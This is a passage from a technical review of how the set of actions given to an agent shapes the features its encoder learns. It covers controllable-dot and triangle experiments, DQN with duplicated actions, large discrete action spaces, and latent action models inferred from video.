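|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | two, controlled separately | 4 | 4 | 4 |
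| Coupled | two that move together | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Distractor | one controlled, one random | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Combined | two controlled separately, one coupled pair, one random | 10 | 6 | 6 |

The first three worlds make the best comparison because each image shows two dots. In the Distractor world, an autoencoder would have to record both dots' positions to redraw the image, but this encoder used only two directions. It used four when the agent controlled the two dots separately.

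The match is exact in all four worlds, but the evidence is thin. The paper lists a single random seed, and it identifies the significant directions by where the variation drops sharply, without a fixed threshold. The variation was uneven among the directions the encoder used. Ivashkov and colleagues expected this, because nothing in the training loss stops the encoder from stretching one direction more than another.

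### One triangle, three sets of actions

In every run of the triangle experiment, an asymmetric triangle moves and turns at random. Because of the asymmetry, a single image shows the triangle's orientation as well as its position. The runs differ only in which changes the data record as actions: none of them, only the horizontal and vertical movements, or the rotation as well.

After training, Ivashkov and colleagues froze each encoder and trained a decoder to redraw the triangle from the representation. They used the decoder only to see what information the encoder had kept.

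| Recorded actions | Reconstruction |
|---|---|
| None | the same average pattern for every image |
| Horizontal and vertical movement | a round blur in the right place |
| Movement and rotation | a sharp triangle in the right place, facing the right way |

The blur is expected if the encoder records position but not orientation. The decoder then has no information about which way the triangle faces, so its best reconstruction is an average over all possible directions, which is roughly round.

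This is the most direct evidence that the set of actions can change what an encoder learns. The second and third runs used the same kind of images and network design, and differed only in whether the rotation counted as an action. But the paper shows reconstructions of just one trajectory and does not measure how accurately a probe could recover the angle. It also leaves out obvious variants, such as recording only the rotation as an action. If the theory is right, an encoder trained that way should preserve the triangle's orientation and lose its position.

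### Uncontrollable or only unpredictable

In both experiments, everything the agent did not control moved at random. The encoder might therefore have dropped the extra dot and the triangle's orientation because they were unpredictable, not because the agent could not control them.

The forward loss penalizes the encoder for recording the random dot's position. Suppose the encoder records the dot's horizontal position, multiplied by a scale c, and the dot's next displacement is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1. The best prediction of the next recorded value is the current one, and its average squared error is c²/3. Recording the position does not help the inverse model, so training can reduce the total loss by shrinking c to zero.

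Suppose the dot always drifts right by the same amount. The forward model can predict its next position exactly, so the error is zero for any value of c, and the ideal losses don't push the encoder to keep the dot or to drop it. In practice the forward model is never perfect, which probably creates some pressure to shrink c, but neither experiment tests whether this pressure is enough to make the encoder drop the dot.

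The Coupled world may be a partial exception. The paper describes sampling dot positions at random for each transition, so the gap between the paired dots may have varied between transitions. The gap is easy to predict because it stays the same when the pair moves. If the gap did vary, the encoder still dropped it, since two directions cannot record both the pair's position and the gap.

The triangle experiment has a form of the same problem. Recording the rotation as an action makes it both controllable and predictable, because the forward model receives the action as an input. If the action is not recorded, the rotation becomes unpredictable noise. A triangle that turned ten degrees by itself at every step would separate the two explanations, because its rotation would be predictable but not controllable. If the reconstruction were still a round blur, unpredictability could not be the reason.

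The run with no actions is even harder to interpret. An action with no numbers in it leaves nothing for the inverse model to predict, so only the forward loss remains and the encoder collapses. The encoder also collapsed in the one-dot world when Ivashkov and colleagues set the weight of the inverse loss to zero, even though the dot was fully controllable and the forward model still received the actions. The collapse therefore shows what happens without the inverse loss, whether or not the agent has any control. A method that prevents collapse in another way, such as SIGReg, might well have kept some information about an uncontrolled triangle.

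The dot-world experiments also don't show which meaning of action-space size matters. The number of values in the action always equalled the number of independent ways the agent could move things, so the number of directions the encoder uses could depend on either. An action with three numbers that moves a dot by (a₁ + a₃, a₂) could distinguish the two possibilities. The images reveal the sum of a₁ and a₃ but not their individual values, so a third direction in the representation would not help the inverse model. The encoder should use two directions if the number depends on what the actions can move, and three if it somehow depends on the length of the action.

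### Where the counts come apart

The planning tasks in the same paper do separate these numbers, although the researchers did not design them to. Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, has a two-number action, but its representation has four significant directions.

Angles are periodic, so a joint at 359 degrees is almost in the same position as one at 1 degree, even though the two numbers are far apart. An encoder can avoid this jump by recording the cosine and sine of each angle, which takes four numbers for two joints. As this encoding predicts, every three-dimensional view of the learned representation looks like a cylinder, and a linear probe recovered the cosines and sines with an R² of 0.946. All possible pairs of angles form the surface of a doughnut, which would fit into three dimensions but not into two, so the shape of the state space puts a lower limit on the number of directions.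 The same effect appeared on the grid with joined edges, where Caselles-Dupré and colleagues needed two numbers for each coordinate.

In Push-T, a two-number action can change five quantities: the pusher's two coordinates, the block's two coordinates and the block's orientation. The pusher's position fills the encoder's first two directions, and a longer tail of weaker directions carries information about the block. The encoder can therefore use more directions than the action has numbers. The inverse model in these tasks also predicts several actions at once, because the data skip five steps between frames. For Reacher, it predicts five two-number actions, or ten numbers in total.

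The training loss affects the learned features as much as the actions do. Ivashkov and colleagues repeated the analysis on encoders trained with SIGReg, using the same data and actions. The variation did not drop sharply after the first few directions, because SIGReg spreads it out. The number of significant directions therefore reflects what the agent controls only if the loss lets the other directions shrink.

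Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues make a similar comparison between two of ACF's test worlds. Grid2D needs only two factors, while FourRooms needs a third for the agent's orientation. But the researchers set the number of features in advance, at two for Grid2D and five for FourRooms, so ACF did not determine how many factors each world needs.

| World | Discrete actions | Features given to ACF | Controllable factors |
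|---|---|---|---|
| Grid2D | 5 | 2 | position (2 numbers) |
| FourRooms | 10 | 5 | position and orientation (3 numbers) |
| DoorKey | 10 | 7 | position, orientation, the key, and whether the door is open |

The number of discrete actions does not reliably indicate the number of factors. FourRooms and DoorKey have the same ten actions, including "pick up" and "open", but only DoorKey has a key and a door to use them on. Grid2D and FourRooms differ not only in their actions but also in their walls, their images and whether positions are continuous, so the difference in ACF's scores cannot be attributed to rotation alone.

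Removing the rotation actions from FourRooms and retraining would be a cleaner test, though the learned features might still include orientation. If the agent started each episode facing a random direction and could not turn, its orientation would be uncontrollable but still control-relevant, because it would determine where the "forward" action leads.

### Other experiments that change the actions

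Several experiments with other methods come close to testing how the set of available actions affects the learned features, but each has an important limitation. Zheng and colleagues gave a simulated cheetah 20 useless action dimensions but did not report whether the image features changed. Lippe and colleagues changed the number of factors in the world along with the actions in their synthetic test. Bengio and colleagues increased the number of actions on their small grid from four to eight but did not check the features learned with eight actions against the true factors.

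The closest experiment to the triangle is probably the nine mazes of Lamb and colleagues, where the encoder kept only the position of the agent whose actions it received. Training a second encoder on the same images with another agent's actions would show directly whether the actions select the features, but it would not change the number of actions.

Designers can change how actions are written without changing what the agent can do. *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written* (2026) compared robot commands written as absolute joint positions with the same commands written relative to the robot's current position. A model predicted future representations from the current one and a sequence of commands. Rewriting the commands in the other form made the model 2.6 to 13.4 times worse at finding the right future frame. The image encoder was frozen, so the study cannot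 show whether rewriting the commands would change the features. *Investigating the Impact of Action Representations in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Schneider, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) found that the form of the actions can significantly affect how well agents learn, partly because it changes how hard the optimisation problem is.

### Agents trained on reward

Reward-trained agents provide much more data on large sets of actions, but mostly about performance. A deep Q-network (DQN) computes a vector of features φ(s) from the state s and estimates the return of each action a as

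Q(s, a) = wₐ · φ(s)

where wₐ is a separate list of weights for that action. An exact duplicate of an action has the same return as the original and can use the same weights, so it requires no new features. An action with a new effect may require some.

Zhou, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Action-Generalization Gap in Deep Q-Learning*, tested duplicates on three simple control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a pendulum and landing a spacecraft. They compared an ordinary DQN with an ideal version that knows which actions are equivalent. After the agent tries action a, the ideal version updates the estimate for every action ã:

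Q(s, ã) ← Q(s, ã) + α K(a, ã) [r + γV(s′) − Q(s, ã)]

α is the learning rate, r is the reward, and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state. K is the similarity between the two actions, from 0 to 1. With exact duplicates, K is 1 for copies of the same action and 0 for all other pairs, so the agent learns about every copy from one attempt.

With five copies of each action, the ordinary DQN took at most twice as long to learn as the ideal version, whereas learning about every copy separately would have taken about five times as long. On the pendulum task, five copies made no difference, but 15 clearly slowed learning, and 50 also worsened final performance. The ideal version did as well with 50 copies as an agent with the original actions, so the task had not become harder. DQN can therefore apply some of what it learns about one action to its copies, but it does this less well as the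 number of copies grows.

Zhou and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, neither of which requires worse features. One is noise in the training updates, and the other is that Q-learning uses the highest estimated value, which tends to be too high when the estimates contain errors. Suppose every action has the same true value and each estimate has an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution. The highest of five estimates is then 1.16 too high on average, and the highest of 50 is 2.25 too high. The researchers measured only learning performance, not φ.

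Actions that were similar but not identical were harder to learn from. When the extra actions were weaker versions of the originals, such as a smaller push on the pendulum, both the DQN and the ideal version took about twice as long. The extra actions had new effects, but they could only change the same factors as the originals.

The results on Atari games depend on the algorithm. Atari games share 18 joystick actions, but designers usually give the agent only those that matter in a given game. Zhou and colleagues found that DQN did much worse in most of the six games tested when it had all 18 actions, or five copies of the useful ones. Adding actions with no effect hurt performance in only one game, Ms Pacman.

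*Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) also compared full and reduced action sets, but with the learning algorithm PPO instead of DQN, and found no clear difference on average. Four of the games appear in both studies. In the racing game Enduro, the full set did better than the reduced one, although the extra actions did nothing new. A larger action set is therefore not enough by itself to cause the losses seen with DQN.

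Kanervisto and colleagues also ran an experiment similar to the grid with four or eight moves, in which an agent had to reach a goal on a flat surface. In one version, each extra action moved the agent in a new direction. In another, the extra actions did nothing. Extra actions did less harm when the agent could press several buttons at once than when it had to choose a single action from a list. This is consistent with the theoretical point that eight moves look simpler when the learner receives them as two motor settings. But the agent received the direction to the goal and its own heading directly, not as an image, so it did not have to find any coordinates.

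### A dog with 10⁵⁶ actions

At the other extreme, Landers, Killian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving and Accelerating Offline RL in Large Discrete Action Spaces*, trained a simulated dog to trot. They divided the range of each of the dog's 38 controls into 3, 10 or 30 levels. Three levels give about 10¹⁸ possible actions, and 30 give about 10⁵⁶. Every version has the same number of controls, and they move the same parts of the body.

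The SPIN method first trains a network to fill in hidden parts of recorded actions, given the state and the rest of the action. It then freezes most of the network and learns a policy on top. SAINT uses the same policy architecture but learns everything at once. The factored policy chooses each control separately. The table shows average returns on the trotting task.

| Levels per control | Factored policy | SAINT | SPIN |
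|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 472.3 | 635.1 | 647.0 |
| 10 | 483.8 | 529.1 | 629.5 |
| 30 | 485.0 | 562.5 | 703.9 |

SPIN's lead over SAINT grows from 12 points to 141, which suggests that learning the structure of the actions first helps more in larger action sets. The returns do not fall steadily as the set grows, perhaps partly because finer levels also allow more precise movements. SPIN's first stage learns which combinations of controls go together in a given state, so the results do not show how features of the world depend on the size of the set.

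Landers and colleagues examined these features only with 30 levels. A linear probe on the pretrained network predicted each control correctly 90.0% of the time and all 38 controls together 4.52% of the time. If the errors were independent, all 38 predictions would be correct only 1.8% of the time (0.90³⁸). Landers and colleagues conclude that the network has learned how the controls work together.

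The comparison with independence is weaker evidence than it looks, because some states may be easier than others. If the probe were right about each control 95% of the time in half of the states and 85% in the other half, with independent errors, it would get all 38 right 7% of the time. An untrained network also beats the independence figure, by a larger factor. Its 76.6% accuracy on single controls implies 0.004% for all 38, but it reached 0.10%. The rise from 0.10% to 4.52% still shows that pretraining produces much more useful features.

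### Actions inferred from video

Most video has no record of actions, and latent action models are designed to infer them. An inverse model looks at two consecutive frames and outputs a vector z, called the latent action, and a forward model predicts the second frame from the first frame and z. The amount of information z can hold is analogous to the size of the action set. If z can hold too much, the inverse model can simply copy the next frame into it.

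Zhang, Pearce and colleagues (2025), in *What Do Latent Action Models Actually Learn?*, worked out what z captures when all the networks are linear. They assume that the next observation is

o′ = o + q + ε

where q is the change caused by the agent's action and ε is every other change. If neither kind of change is correlated with the current observation, training is equivalent to principal component analysis of q + ε. A latent action with d numbers captures the d directions in which the combined change varies most.

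Suppose the robot's horizontal moves have a variance of 4 and its vertical moves a variance of 1, while a flickering screen changes the observation in a third direction with a variance of 2. z captures these directions in order of variance, whether or not the robot controls them. If z has one number, it captures the horizontal moves. If it has two, as many as the robot's real action, it also captures the flicker. It captures the vertical moves only when it has three.

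If only the agent's actions cause change, a latent action with at least as many dimensions as the real action captures it completely. When other things also change, no size is guaranteed to work, because a small latent action may miss some of the agent's actions and a large one will also encode changes on the screen. Zhang and colleagues find that training the model to predict the true action as well helps, but this requires some labelled data.

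Garrido, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Latent Action World Models In The Wild*, varied how much information latent actions could carry, using a large collection of online videos. Each latent action is a vector of 128 numbers, which they restricted in three ways: by penalising nonzero values, by adding noise, or by allowing only a fixed list of codes. The first two methods let them set the capacity almost anywhere between no latent action and an unrestricted vector. The codes had trouble adapting to complex videos, and their prediction error stayed close to that of a model with no latent action. With penalised or noisy latent actions, the model could represent a man walking into the scene, but with codes it captured only some of the motion.

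Garrido and colleagues found that giving the latent actions more capacity lowered the prediction error, but the lowest error was not always best for later tasks, because the latent actions also have to be easy to identify. They kept the image encoder frozen, so their sweep shows how capacity affects the inferred actions, not how a set of actions affects the features of the world.

*ELA* (2026), which learns robot policies from video demonstrations, represents each latent action as a sequence of codes from a fixed list. It varies the capacity of these latent actions on two simulated manipulation tasks. The first table shows results for different numbers of codes per action, and the second for different list lengths.

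| Codes per latent action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 |
| 16 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 0.78 |

| Codes in the list | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 625 | 0.47 |
| 6,561 | 0.83 |
| 16,807 | little or no further gain |

How the codes divide up the information seems to matter as well as their total capacity. Four codes from a list of 6,561 can carry about 51 bits. Sixteen codes from a list of 625 can carry about 149 bits, nearly three times as much, but the version that uses them succeeds less often. *ELA* reports only success rates for these sweeps, so they do not show what the extra codes recorded.

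In *Why Latent Actions Fail, and How to Prevent It*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2026) tested whether latent actions contain information about things the agent does not control. They proved that, in a linear model, the best latent action always depends on the next state of the background when the background changes in enough different ways. This is because the forward model has to reproduce the next frame, and the latent action is its only source of information about what is new in that frame.

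They then tested an existing model, LAPA, on videos of robot arms, using altered copies that show a different robot making the same movements. They gave the inverse model a current frame with the original robot and a next frame with the other one, then gave the forward model the same current frame and the resulting latent action z. The prediction resembled the other robot. If z had contained only the movement, the prediction would have shown the original robot after moving.

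Lee and colleagues also varied the number of dimensions in the latent action z in their linear model and measured how much z changed when only the background changed. Training z to predict a target that does not depend on the background, such as the true action, made z more consistent across backgrounds. But their guarantee covers all of z only if the target has at least as many dimensions as z. If a robot's action has seven dimensions and z has 32, the target leaves at least 25 directions of z unconstrained, and these may still carry information about the background.

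The features also influence the latent actions, whereas in the triangle experiment the recorded actions determined what the encoder kept. The latent action model often attended to the background when given raw pixels, but concentrated on the parts of the scene that mattered for the robot's task when given features from DINOv2, a pretrained image encoder.
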